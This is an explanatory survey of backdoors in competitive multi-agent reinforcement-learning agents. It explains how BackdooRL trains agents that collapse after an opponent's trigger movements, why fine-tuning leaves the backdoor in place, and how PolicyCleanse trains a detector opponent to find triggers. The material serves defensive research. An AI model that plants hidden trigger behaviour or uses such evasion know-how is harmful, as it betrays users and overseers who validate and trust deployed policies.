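# Detecting and removing backdoors from trained agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

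## Backdoored policies and the games used to study them

A backdoor in a trained agent is hidden behaviour that somebody planted during training and that appears only in response to a particular input, called the trigger. In a competitive game, an opponent's movements can serve as the trigger. For example, two simulated humanoids, one red and one blue, run towards finish lines at opposite ends of a flat field. The blue runner wins about half its races against ordinary opponents. In one race, the red runner holds still for a moment or bends its left arm, and the blue runner falls over, although nobody has touched it or tampered with its sensors. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built the first agents of this kind in *BACKDOORL*, and Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) followed in *PolicyCleanse* with what they believe to be the first method for finding them. A defender who receives the blue runner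 wants to know whether it has a backdoor, which movements trigger it, and how to make the runner safe to use.

### Reward, return and the two-player game

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. The function that maps observations to actions is the policy, here a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

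$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Most of this research uses the games from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), which sets $\gamma$ at 0.995, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61% of an immediate one.

The standard model of two agents in the same environment is a two-player Markov game, in which both players act at every step. It consists of a set of states $S$ (roughly, where both bodies are and how they are moving), a set of actions for each player, $A_1$ and $A_2$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probabilities of the next state based on the current state and both players' actions, and a reward function for each player, $R_1$ and $R_2$.

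Suppose now that player 2 keeps a fixed policy $\pi_2$. From player 1's side, player 2 is then just part of the environment, and the game shrinks to a single-player problem, a Markov decision process, with

$$T_1(s,a_1)=T(s,a_1,a_2),\qquad R_1'(s,a_1,s')=R_1(s,a_1,a_2,s'),\qquad a_2\sim\pi_2(\cdot\mid s).$$

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used this reduction to train opponents that beat a frozen policy. They argue that a frozen policy is a realistic assumption because operators of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Player 1 still has to learn by playing. Even with perfect knowledge of the game's physics, it does not know the dynamics of the reduced problem, because they depend on the frozen policy, which is unknown to it.

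A defender can put the suspect agent in player 2's place and reverse the sign of its reward. Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, write the search for a trigger as a search for the opponent's action sequence $a_{1:T}$ that does the suspect most harm:

$$\max_{a_{1:T}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\left(-R^{\text{suspect}}_t\right)\right]$$

This maximisation always returns a result, because even a clean agent has a worst opponent. Whether the result indicates a backdoor depends on how badly the suspect agent fails and how well a clean agent does against the same moves.

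### The backdoored policy as a two-part function

Wang and colleagues define the behaviour that the attacker wants as a switch between two policies, and most later work on these games keeps the definition:

$$\pi(s)=\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{until the trigger occurs}\\ \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{once the trigger occurs}\end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{win}}$ is a normal, well-trained policy and $\pi_{\text{fail}}$ is one that loses, preferably fast. An attacker could ship this as a program with an explicit branch, but anyone who read the code would see the branch and the variable that records whether the trigger has occurred. Wang and colleagues therefore train one network to imitate both policies, so the switch exists only as a pattern in the weights and the network follows the definition approximately. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) allow for this approximation in *BehaviorGuard*,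 which defines a backdoored policy as *close to* a clean policy on ordinary inputs and *close to* the attacker's chosen behaviour on triggered ones. Their defence depends on the imitation being imperfect, since they expect the imperfections to leave traces even when no trigger is present.

Triggers differ in how they reach the agent and how long they last. In single-agent video games, the trigger is usually a small patch of altered pixels that is either present in the agent's current observation or absent from it. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) call these perturbation-based attacks and distinguish them from adversary-agent attacks, in which the trigger reaches the victim only through the opponent's actions and the simulated world's response to them. Adversary-agent triggers take time to carry out. The default one in Guo and colleagues' experiments lasts 25 steps, and a humanoid's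 action at each step is a list of 17 numbers, so a defender would need 425 continuous values to specify the trigger exactly, and would first have to guess its length. For comparison, the patch that Yu and colleagues use as their example of a one-step trigger covers nine pixels.

### How such a policy reaches a user, and what the user can do with it

Training a good competitive agent takes a lot of simulated play. Gleave and colleagues put the training of the publicly released policies for these games at 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Chen and colleagues add that designing rewards and tuning settings also takes work, and conclude that people will increasingly get ready-made policies from vendors and public repositories. In Wang and colleagues' threat model, the user either pays a developer to train a policy or downloads one, and the developer may change the normal training procedure in any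 way. The user can spot suspicious program code but cannot detect a backdoor by inspecting the weights.

Training one's own policy does not fully remove the risk of a backdoor. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) consider a victim that trains alongside an externally supplied agent. That agent has read-only access to its own observations and, like a benign agent, influences the victim only through its actions, but it can still implant a backdoor in the victim. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) divide the development of a reinforcement-learning system into five stages and look for vulnerabilities in the third-party components that developers reuse unmodified. One of their attacks directly edits the weights of a finished policy, using no training data.

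A defender's options against a backdoor depend on their access to the policy. A defender who has the weights can retrain the network and inspect its internal activity. Black-box access only lets the defender run the policy and watch its actions, as with a model behind a paid interface. The amount of information available through black-box access also varies. Yu and colleagues' detector uses the probability that the policy assigns to each possible action, while an interface might return only a single action.

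A simulator is a separate resource that, at a minimum, lets the defender run games against the suspect agent and record the rewards. Some methods also require the simulator to return to a chosen moment in a game so that the defender can try a different move from there. The method of Chen and colleagues requires this, and they argue that the assumption is mild because developers of robots and communication networks already test policies in simulation before release.

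The last resource is clean data, meaning records of play that the defender trusts to contain no trigger. Guo and Huang assume the defender has a clean test environment in which to collect them. Yu and colleagues calibrate their detector on clean executions but assume that the defender lacks the resources to retrain anything. A single method can also have different requirements for detection and repair. Guo and colleagues search for a trigger using only the suspect agent's behaviour, observations and rewards, but their repair retrains the policy, which requires changing its weights.

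### Training, copying and memory

Most of the policies here, and several of the tools for examining them, come from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm. The agent plays a batch of games with its current weights. A second network, the value network, estimates how much return to expect from each state, and the algorithm uses it to score every action by its advantage $\hat A_t$, that is, by how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. PPO then makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, with a limit on the size of the change. If $\ell_t$ is the probability of the action under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, PPO maximises

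$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\ell_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\ell_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right].$$

With the usual $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of an action that worked well by more than a fifth does not increase the training objective any further. Guo and colleagues use the same algorithm to train their detector agent, the opponent that looks for triggers. They assume that the defender does not have the suspect's value network, which would directly estimate the suspect's expected return.

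Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning, with no reward, to train a policy to reproduce the actions in recorded games. It minimises the total distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones across the recorded states. The resulting policy is only as good as the recordings. Wang and colleagues insert the backdoor by cloning recordings in which the victim plays well until a trigger occurs and badly afterwards. Guo and colleagues later use cloning for repair, on recordings in which they have replaced the bad actions with better ones.

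Whether a policy can hold this sort of backdoor depends partly on its memory. A feed-forward network (multilayer perceptron, or MLP) computes its action from the present observation alone. A recurrent network, such as the commonly used long short-term memory network (LSTM), also carries an internal state from one step to the next. The trigger in these games is brief and the failure takes longer, so the policy must keep failing after the opponent returns to normal movement. Wang and colleagues chose LSTMs for this reason. They say the memory lasts hundreds of steps and fades over time, which is also why they wanted a victim that fails quickly.

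The single-player reduction described earlier holds for an LSTM only if $s$ includes the network's internal state, because its action depends on that state as well as on the positions of the bodies. A defender who restarts a game from the middle therefore has to restore the suspect's internal state along with its posture. Memory also complicates the experiments. All of Guo and colleagues' backdoored agents are LSTMs, while their clean agents for Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass are feed-forward networks, so comparing the two groups in those games cannot entirely separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the architecture.

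### The games

Bansal and colleagues built the games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies. The ant is a four-legged body with eight joints the policy controls, and the humanoid is a two-legged one with 17, so an action is a list of eight or 17 numbers. Each player observes its own joints and the contact forces on its body. It also observes its opponent's position and joint angles, which is important for backdoors.

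In Run to Goal, two players start face to face, each with a goal behind the opponent, and the first to reach their goal wins. You Shall Not Pass uses the same field, but only one player runs while the other tries to block it. Sumo is played in a round arena, where each player tries to knock the other down or push it out. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues use a fourth game, a penalty shoot-out called Kick and Defend, in their backdoor experiments. Both groups also use only humanoids in Sumo. When Guo and colleagues tried to plant backdoors in Sumo ants, the agents mostly stood still, and the games ran long and ended in ties.

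The table gives the observation and action sizes that Guo and colleagues report for each player, and the results that Wang and colleagues recorded when two clean agents played each other.

| Game and body | Observation / action size | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ant | 122 / 8 | 51.0% | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid | 380 / 17 | 47.4% | 1.4% | 51.2% |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoid | 380 / 17 | 49.5% | 0.0% | 50.5% |
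| Sumo, humanoid | 395 / 17 | 35.5% | 34.4% | 30.1% |

An agent without a backdoor therefore wins about half its games, or closer to a third in Sumo. A repaired agent that wins 45% of its Run to Goal games has recovered nearly all of its lost performance.

In Bansal and colleagues' scoring, a winner receives +1000 and a loser −1000, but both players receive −1000 if neither runner reaches its goal or a Sumo bout ends in a draw. Training therefore penalizes a tie as heavily as a loss, whereas the results tables list ties separately. Looking only at losses can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues triggered the backdoor in their humanoid in Run to Goal, its losses fell from 52.2% to 20.8% of games because 69.3% of games now ended in ties. Its win rate, which dropped from 47.1% to 9.9%, is the better measure of the damage.

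The Sumo rules also differ between papers. In Wang and colleagues' version, the match is a tie if a wrestler falls before any contact. Gleave and colleagues changed the rule so that the wrestler left standing wins, with or without contact. A backdoor that makes a wrestler collapse untouched therefore produces a tie under the first rule and a loss under the second. You Shall Not Pass doesn't have this ambiguity, because the runner either gets through or does not.

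### Three different successes

Papers on defence report three sorts of result, and a method can do well on one and poorly on another.

Detection means deciding whether an agent is backdoored or clean. Finding the trigger means producing a series of moves that makes the agent fail. For humanoids, both Guo et al. and Chen et al. count a series as a trigger if the agent falls. Ants seldom fall so visibly, so both groups look instead for a loss of reward far outside the normal range. The moves don't have to match the ones the attacker chose in either case, so Guo et al. call them pseudo-triggers.

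The two results differ because Guo and colleagues repeat the search under many random seeds, each fixing a different starting position, and declare an agent infected if the search succeeds on at least one. Their trigger detection success rate (TDSR) is the share of seeds that succeed. If a search works on only 10% of seeds and the seeds behave independently, 30 seeds will yield at least one trigger about 96% of the time, so a weak search can still give nearly perfect detection. Under the same assumption, a search that wrongly finds a trigger in a clean agent on 1% of seeds would flag that agent as infected about 26% of the time over 30 seeds. A high detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate for clean agents.

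Guo and Huang's detector evaluates single time steps during play, so its scores should not be compared directly with results from detectors that evaluate a whole agent.

Two win rates measure whether a defence has restored play. The agent should win again when the opponent performs the trigger, and still win as often as before when the opponent does not. A defender might retrain the policy, or leave the weights alone and override particular actions during the game. Neither approach strictly requires knowing the trigger. Yu and colleagues replace actions that look abnormal without identifying their cause, and such a defence could protect a user who never learns what the opponent did. Conversely, a defender who has found a good pseudo-trigger may still fail to remove the response to the attacker's own trigger if the two sequences of movement are different enough.

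## BackdooRL: a backdoor set off by an opponent's movements, and the first attempt to retrain it away

Before 2021, most backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning depended on editing what the agent saw, for instance by adding a patch of pixels to an Atari screen. Wang and colleagues, who presented BackdooRL at the 2021 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, considered settings where an attacker cannot do this. For example, someone attacking a self-driving car can drive another car into view of its camera but cannot make a landmark disappear. *BAFFLE* (2022), a paper on backdoors hidden in recorded training data, describes the BackdooRL trigger as a sequence of legal actions by the opponent. Wang and colleagues cite one similar earlier attack, in which a car sets off a backdoor in a learned traffic controller by speeding up or slowing down. They regard it as closer to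 the Atari attacks because the controller does not interact with the vehicles the way a player interacts with an opponent.

The restriction on the attacker also makes the trigger harder to filter out. A filter can look for a pixel patch that doesn't belong on the screen, but during a BackdooRL trigger the victim sees only an opponent making physically possible movements within the rules. A filter would have to distinguish a suspicious series of movements from all the other odd things opponents do.

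### Remembering the trigger and failing fast

The victim's memory of the trigger fades, so Wang and colleagues needed a behaviour that loses the game before the memory is gone. Standing still was too slow, because a motionless ant in Run to Goal blocks its opponent's path, and the opponent spends many steps getting around it. They instead trained a separate policy to lose, by rewarding it for a low return and penalising it for every step the game lasted. Against a normal opponent, this fast-failing policy took 54 steps on average to fail in Run to Goal with humanoids, compared with 110 for an agent that did nothing. For ants the saving was smaller, from 266 steps to 223.

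The choice of failing behaviour affects how much harm the backdoor does. Guo and colleagues later built victims that stand still or move at random once triggered, and these failed less often than the fast-failing kind, in at most 39.4% of games for ants and 75.9% for humanoids. A fast failure is also easier for a defender to notice, such as a humanoid falling over within a second or two of an opponent's gesture.

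### What the trigger does to the results

Wang and colleagues recorded how the backdoored agents fared with and without the trigger.

| Game and body | Win: untriggered → triggered | Tie: untriggered → triggered | Loss: untriggered → triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ant | 49.9% → 23.8% | 5.1% → 2.4% | 45.0% → 73.8% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid | 47.1% → 9.9% | 0.7% → 69.3% | 52.2% → 20.8% |
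| You Shall Not Pass, humanoid | 49.9% → 17.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 50.1% → 83.0% |
| Sumo, humanoid | 28.1% → 10.9% | 42.2% → 54.7% | 29.7% → 34.4% |

The victim's win rate falls by 17 to 37 percentage points, but the lost wins all become losses in only two of the games. The triggered humanoid in Run to Goal mostly ties, and in Sumo ties account for about 12 of the 17 points. If Wang and colleagues kept Bansal and colleagues' scoring, which penalises a tie as heavily as a loss, training a policy for the lowest possible return would not have favoured losses over ties.

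The ant keeps nearly half of its wins when triggered, the largest share among the four games. It also takes by far the longest to fail, as one would expect if the memory of the trigger fades before the game ends. The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. The three humanoid games don't show the same pattern, since Sumo has the fastest failure but not the largest relative drop in wins. The ant also differs from a humanoid in many other ways, including that it has four legs and seldom falls.

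Without the trigger, three of the four backdoored agents have win rates within about a point of the clean baseline, so they are hard to tell from clean agents by their results. The fourth, the Sumo agent, wins 28.1% of its games, against 35.5% for a clean agent. Wang and colleagues measured win rates over 1,000 games, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about four points in samples of that size, so the backdoor probably made the Sumo agent somewhat worse at ordinary play. When Guo and colleagues rebuilt this agent, they found that it often fails in response to movements that merely differ from a normal opponent's, including the aimless movements of an untrained detector agent. They suspect that it has overfitted to normal opponents. Whatever the cause, finding a trigger in Sumo is a much easier test of a defence than finding one in the other games.

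### How BackdooRL became the standard test

Guo and colleagues adopted BackdooRL because it was the only effective backdoor attack they knew of for competitive games at the time. They trained 50 backdoored agents for each game, each with its own random trigger, and 50 clean ones for comparison. They also tested a version designed to escape their detector. Yu and colleagues still used BackdooRL for their competitive games in 2026.

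The same attack can weaken separately trained agents by very different amounts. When Chen and colleagues trained their own backdoored humanoids for Run to Goal, the trigger reduced the win rate to 34.7%, compared with 47.0% for clean agents. The corresponding agent of Wang and colleagues fell to 9.9%. A defence that raised the win rate to 40% would therefore be a large improvement for Wang's agent but a small one for Chen's. It is more useful to compare defences by the share of lost wins each restores, measured on the agents it was tested on.

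Triggers also vary in length and timing. With ants in Run to Goal, Wang and colleagues measured a win rate of 40.9% after a five-step trigger and 5.0% after a 100-step trigger. They usually placed the trigger at the start of a game, but delayed it in Sumo, where a wrestler who falls before any contact only ties. A defender who searched only the opening moves of a Sumo bout would miss the trigger.

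### Fine-tuning on normal games

Wang and colleagues also tried the first defence, which was to retrain the victims on normal games. The idea came from work on image classifiers, where continued training on clean examples can weaken a backdoor. The team generated 1,000 normal episodes, trained each victim on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data), and tested it for 1,000 games in each environment. Retraining requires access to the victim's weights and to normal games, but no knowledge of the trigger.

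To compare the games, let $w_{\text{normal}}$ be the backdoored agent's win rate without the trigger, $w_{\text{trig}}$ its win rate with the trigger, and $w_{\text{tuned}}$ its win rate with the trigger after fine-tuning. The share of the lost wins that fine-tuning restores is then

$$\frac{w_{\text{tuned}}-w_{\text{trig}}}{w_{\text{normal}}-w_{\text{trig}}}.$$

For the ant this gives $(39.0-23.8)/(49.9-23.8)$, or about 58%.

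| Game and body | Triggered win rate before | Triggered win rate after | Share of lost wins restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, ant | 23.8% | 39.0% | 58% |
| Run to Goal, humanoid | 9.9% | 5.0% | −13% |
| You Shall Not Pass, humanoid | 17.0% | 23.8% | 21% |
| Sumo, humanoid | 10.9% | 22.5% | 67% |

Fine-tuning helped in three games and did harm in the fourth. The best result was in Sumo, but that figure overstates the defence's effect because the Sumo agent was already performing poorly before its backdoor was triggered. Measured against the clean agent's 35.5%, the restored share is 47%. Using the clean baseline hardly changes the figures for the other three games.

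These results are too sparse to show how much of the backdoor survived. Wang and colleagues report only one win rate per game after fine-tuning, with no spread over repeated training runs. The drop from 9.9% to 5.0% is larger than chance would usually produce over 1,000 games, but another run of the same procedure might have given a different win rate. They also give no win rate for the fine-tuned agents when the opponent does not use the trigger. An agent could win more triggered games because its response to the trigger has weakened, or because it now plays better in the games where the trigger has no effect. The untriggered win rate would help to distinguish these explanations.

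Guo and colleagues later ran the same kind of fine-tuning on their own agents, as a baseline for their method, which retrains the victim on triggers found by a search. They report that fine-tuning significantly raised win rates for ants in Run to Goal and for humanoids in You Shall Not Pass. The recovery is therefore not limited to one set of agents, but it was again partial, since their own method did better in every game.

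### Why normal games leave the triggered response in place

Wang and colleagues continued fine-tuning for another 500 epochs, but the win rates stayed within about 1% of where they had been. They conjecture that fine-tuning can strengthen the winning behaviour but cannot make the agent entirely forget the failing one, because the trigger seldom occurs in normal play.

The training objective shows why this is plausible. Training in epochs over recorded episodes suggests behaviour cloning, in which case fine-tuning minimises

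$$L(\theta)=\sum_i\sum_t \ell\!\left(\pi_\theta(s_i^{(0)},\dots,s_i^{(t)}),\,a_i^{(t)}\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\ell$ measures the distance between two actions, and the policy's input is everything the victim has observed in game $i$ up to step $t$, since a recurrent network can use all of it. If no recorded game contains the trigger, no term in the sum measures what the policy does after a trigger. Two networks that play identically in normal games then get the same score, even if only one collapses when the opponent bends an arm, so training doesn't favor either one.

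The victim also starts fine-tuning with a low error on normal games, because it learned its normal behaviour by imitating a good policy in them, and a low error usually produces small changes to the weights. Switching from cloning to reinforcement learning would not solve the problem either, because an agent that meets only normal opponents never gets a bad reward for its response to the trigger.

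Fine-tuning may have partly worked because the same weights produce both normal and triggered behaviour, so adjusting them for normal games can disturb the triggered response by accident. Such side effects could as easily strengthen the response as weaken it, which would fit the mixed results. In Sumo, there may be a more specific reason. If the victim treats any unfamiliar movement as a trigger, more normal games could teach it that more movements are harmless, which would weaken the response even if the trigger never appeared in the data. Nobody has tested either explanation on these agents.

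Wang and colleagues conjecture that the result is worse in Run to Goal with humanoids because the agent overfits, adapting too closely to the 1,000 episodes and losing general skill. An overfitted agent should also do worse against opponents that never use the trigger, which is another reason the missing untriggered win rates would be useful. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works only in an "extremely limited sense" and add that it requires information about the trigger. Since the procedure they tested uses only normal episodes, the second remark makes more sense as a description of what fine-tuning would need to succeed.

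Training for another 500 epochs tests whether the agent needed more training, but not whether it needed fresh games. A later experiment in *Fox in the Henhouse* comes closer to testing that, though with a different attack and game. The victim is a recurrent policy for Surround, a two-player Atari game, and the attacker wants the trigger to make it perform a specific short series of actions. The defence has the victim keep training against normal opponents. After 64,000 additional steps, the trigger's success rate had fallen by only about 5%, to 78.5%. It fell to 69.7% after 102,400 steps but barely changed after that, and was still 69.5% after 128,000.

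The victim's average return in games without the trigger stayed between 9.4 and 9.6 throughout, so ordinary play gave no sign that the backdoor was still there. When the opponent spent 30% of its steps on trigger actions, the return was 1.3 after 64,000 steps of fine-tuning and 3.1 after 128,000. Liu and colleagues interpret further normal play as diluting the triggers in the victim's training history, and their attack already works when triggers are rare in that history. On this view, the backdoor should weaken slowly as normal games accumulate. That is slightly more hopeful than if normal play provided no training signal against the backdoor, but the experiment covers one victim in one game, and its last few measurements give little indication that the backdoor keeps weakening.

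To change the triggered response directly, a defender needs games in which it occurs. Wang and colleagues could have produced such games at will because they had chosen the trigger. Someone who has downloaded the policy must first find a series of moves that makes it fail.

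## PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to search for the trigger

PolicyCleanse searches for such moves by training a second agent against the suspect agent. This detector agent plays the suspect repeatedly from one starting position and receives a reward when the suspect does badly. Guo and colleagues repeat the training from other starting positions, and they declare the suspect backdoored if any of these searches finds moves that make it fail. The method first appeared in a 2022 preprint as TrojanSeeker, and a revised version followed at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2023.

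### What failure looks like from outside

The search needs a way to detect when the opponent's moves have triggered the backdoor. Guo and colleagues ran the two policies that an attacker blends into a backdoored agent, the winning one and the failing one, separately against an opponent that moved at random. They tracked each policy's cumulative reward under different random seeds. The totals were hard to tell apart for the first few steps. The failing policy then fell further and further behind, and the gap was easy to see after about 40 steps.

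An agent that has switched to its failing behaviour therefore keeps losing even if its opponent stands still and waits. Adding up the rewards over a few dozen steps of waiting also gives information similar to what the missing value network would provide, only more slowly.

In this experiment the failing policy ran on its own, with no trigger and no memory, so the result doesn't show that a backdoored network keeps failing for long enough after its opponent goes still. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence of this. They sampled 500 of their victim's games to check how fast it failed. The games generally lasted 40 to 100 steps, and most lasted 60 to 70.

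### Moves close to the trigger

In the first version of the work, the preprint *Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Li and Liu (2022) gave another argument for why a search could succeed. They added random errors of increasing size to the trigger moves and ran each game 1,000 times. The backdoored agents failed most often after the exact trigger, but they still failed after slightly wrong ones, less often as the errors grew. Guo, Li and Liu call this "smooth degradation".

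The default trigger consists of 425 continuous numbers, so a search that had to match all of them exactly would be hopeless. If approximate triggers also work, the detector can search for a region instead, and its chance of success rises as it moves closer to the centre, which a training algorithm can use to guide the search.

The conference version drops this argument and relies only on the delayed failure, but the method still seems to need a similar argument. In the humanoid games, the detector acts for only 10 steps, while the planted trigger lasts 25, so the detector can't reproduce the full trigger. Whenever it succeeds against a humanoid, the agent must have reacted to part of the trigger, to something resembling it, or to unrelated moves.

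### One round of the search

A single search trains one detector on one random seed. Each round goes as follows:

1. The defender starts a game from the position that the seed fixes, with the suspect's policy frozen.
2. The detector plays against the suspect for $N$ steps, where $N$ is 40 for ants and 10 for humanoids. At each step, it receives the suspect's reward with the sign reversed.
3. The detector then stands idle for $M=50$ steps while the suspect plays on. The defender adds up the suspect's rewards over these steps and reverses the sign, which gives a number called $R_{\text{sum}}$.
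4. The detector gets a final reward of +1000 if the suspect has failed and −1000 if it has not. A humanoid has failed if it falls. An ant has failed if $R_{\text{sum}}$ reaches a threshold $T$.
5. PPO updates the detector's weights, and the next round begins.

Guo and colleagues call step 2 the performing phase and step 3 the observing phase. Over many rounds, PPO looks for detector weights $\theta$ that maximise

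$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t R^{\text{suspect}}_t+\gamma^N R_{\text{final}}\right],$$

where $R_{\text{final}}$ is the +1000 or −1000. The idle steps enter this formula only through that one number. The detector makes no decisions during them, so there is nothing in them for PPO to adjust.

Once the detector can pass the test in step 4, the final reward far outweighs the per-step rewards, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an ant normally earns 0.5 per step. With $\gamma=0.995$ and $N=40$, the detector loses about 18 points over the performing phase, and the final reward adds or subtracts about 818. A failed round therefore scores about −836 and a successful one about +800.

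Until the detector happens on a series of actions that works, it can learn only from the rewards given during the round. Every unsuccessful round ends with the same −1000, whether the suspect came close to failing or was unaffected, so the final reward doesn't show which moves were nearly right. This is probably part of the reason many searches fail and outcomes vary so much between seeds. Chen and colleagues, who call the detector a "probing policy", later replaced it with a planner that searches over action sequences directly, and they report much higher success rates.

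The detector is a small network with two layers of 64 units and no memory, whereas the backdoored agents are two-layer LSTMs with 128 units per layer. The detector gets the same kinds of observation as the suspect agent and can make the same movements.

### How long to act and how long to wait

Guo and colleagues chose $N$ partly from earlier results and partly by trying values on a separate set of backdoored agents. They cite BackdooRL's finding that ants trained on a 25-step trigger respond best to a 40-step one, and they set $N = 40$ for ants. A defender who suspects an unfamiliar attack has no such agents to tune on, so the published detection rates may be somewhat better than a defender would get in practice.

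To test the waiting time more systematically, they varied $M$ between 20 and 60 steps on humanoids. They ran the search on 50 backdoored agents with 60 seeds each and counted an agent as detected if any seed produced a trigger. Detection improved with longer waits and was best at 50 steps. They report the same conclusion for ants.

With 60 searches per agent, the detector misses many agents only if each search rarely succeeds. If every agent were equally hard to catch, a detection rate of 90% over 60 independent seeds would mean that each search succeeded only about 4% of the time. The shorter waits must therefore have made individual searches much less effective, at least for some agents. The best wait also fits the speed of the attack, since ten steps of acting and 50 of waiting make 60, which is about when most of Wang and colleagues' games ended. A backdoor that makes the agent fail more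 slowly would still be under way when the defender stops watching, and an attacker who knows this can exploit it.

### The threshold for ants

For ants, the sign of failure is an unusually low reward. The defender first lets the suspect agent play 500 times against an opponent that does nothing, recording $R_{\text{sum}}$ over $M$ steps each time. These values show what is normal for this ant, so the defender doesn't need a clean agent for comparison.

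The spread of the values is measured by the median absolute deviation (MAD): take each value's distance from the median, ignoring the sign, then take the median of those distances. A few extreme games hardly affect it, whereas they could inflate a standard deviation and push the threshold too high. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the values follow a bell curve. Guo and colleagues set the threshold four of these units above the median:

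$$T=\text{median}+4\times1.4826\times\text{MAD}.$$

The cut-off of four comes from earlier work on backdoors in image classifiers.

Take seven invented values of $R_{\text{sum}}$ in place of 500: −30, −28, −27, −25, −24, −22 and −20. The median is −25. The distances from it are 5, 3, 2, 0, 1, 3 and 5, and their median is 3. The threshold is then

$$T=-25+4\times1.4826\times3\approx-7.2.$$

Since $R_{\text{sum}}$ has the reverse sign of the reward, this ant normally earns about 25 points while its opponent stands idle. If it earns 7.2 or less after the detector's moves, the defender counts those moves as a trigger. A score of 50 points would be just as unusual, but it would not count because it falls on the other side of the median.

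If rewards followed a bell curve, a value four standard deviations above the middle would turn up about once in 30,000 games. But rewards in a physics simulator may not follow one, and an ant that occasionally trips over its own legs would produce low totals far more often. The 500 baseline games also involve no disturbance, while in the search the ant has just spent 40 steps with an active opponent. Crossing the threshold shows that something has gone badly wrong for the ant, but the defender still has to work out the cause.

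The baseline would also break down if the opponent's stillness were itself the trigger, as it was in all four of Wang and colleagues' games. Against an idle opponent, one of their ants would presumably fail in most of the 500 baseline games, so failure would look normal and the threshold would be too high to detect the backdoor. A humanoid, by contrast, would fall whatever the detector did, so the defender would detect the backdoor but attribute it to the wrong moves. Guo and colleagues gave each of their agents its own random trigger moves, so their results don't cover this case.

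### Many starting positions

Even the attacker's own trigger doesn't work from every starting position. The 2022 preprint gives a figure of about 70%, which appears to be the share of starts from which the backdoor activates. A single search could therefore fail because of an unlucky start, even if the detector is sound. Guo and colleagues regard each seed as in effect a different game, so they keep the seed fixed within each search and train a separate detector for each seed.

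The TDSR, the share of seeds that yield a trigger, measures how well the search works. PolicyCleanse judges an agent to be backdoored if even one seed yields a trigger, so a TDSR of 2% leads to the same verdict as one of 90%.

### Detection results

Guo and colleagues ran the search on their 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each game, using 500 random seeds. Within 2,000 training iterations, the search found a trigger on at least 11.6% of seeds for ants and at least 36.6% for humanoids. It found none in the clean agents. They report that, with many seeds running in parallel, they classified every agent correctly within 2,500 iterations.

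The search succeeded less often against the variants that stand still or move at random once triggered. These agents also fail less often when the opponent performs the real trigger, so a detector would pass its test less often even if it found the right moves. Results varied more in Run to Goal with ants and You Shall Not Pass than in Run to Goal with humanoids. Guo and colleagues think this is because the agents in those two games are more competitive, but they don't test it. The Sumo results are the least informative because the backdoored wrestlers often fall even against an untrained detector.

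Correct results for 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents also leave some room for error. If the method wrongly flagged 5.8% of clean agents, it would still classify all 50 correctly about one time in 20. By the same calculation, the true detection rate in a single game could be as low as 94%. Pooling the 200 clean agents from all four games lowers the possible false alarm rate to about 1.5%, if the rate is the same in each game.

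### From success per seed to success per agent

If each search succeeds with probability $p$ and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

The defender needs 25 seeds at $p=0.116$, or 7 at $p=0.366$, for a 95% chance of catching an agent. Catching all of 50 such agents with the same probability takes 56 or 16 seeds. With 500 seeds, the chance of missing even one agent is negligible. The perfect detection rate is therefore expected even at these modest success rates, so it adds little evidence that the individual searches are good.

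In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues varied the number of seeds. For each of 50 agents, they drew $K$ seeds at random, checked whether any had produced a trigger, and repeated this 1,000 times. With one seed, they detected about 80% of the agents in three of the games. With three or more, they detected all of them.

With a single random seed, the detection rate is the average TDSR, so in three games the average search must have succeeded about 80% of the time. Three seeds would then detect $1-0.2^3$, or about 99%, of agents, which fits the reported result. The earlier figures of 11.6% and 36.6% are lower bounds, and they probably describe the hardest cases, though Guo and colleagues don't say which agents they come from. If those rates applied to every agent, three seeds would detect only about 31% or 75% of agents, too few to fit the reported result.

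If the search always worked on four agents in five and never on the fifth, it would detect 80% of them on average however many seeds were used. The rise to full detection with three seeds rules this out for the agents tested. Some agents with other kinds of backdoor might still have a $p$ of zero, in which case no number of seeds would help.

The 80% is also higher than the roughly 70% of starts from which the planted trigger is supposed to work, though the two numbers come from different experiments and may not be comparable. A detector does have the advantage that it can fit its moves to the starting position, while the attacker's trigger is the same series of moves in every game. But moves found on one seed may not work from another.

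### What the repeated searches cost

Trying more seeds takes more computing time. On a machine with an Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card, Guo and colleagues measured about 138 minutes per 1,000 training iterations for ants and 154 for humanoids. A full run of 2,500 iterations took 357 minutes for ants and 381 for humanoids. They consider the computing time acceptable and say that 1,000 iterations are generally enough to find at least one pseudo-trigger.

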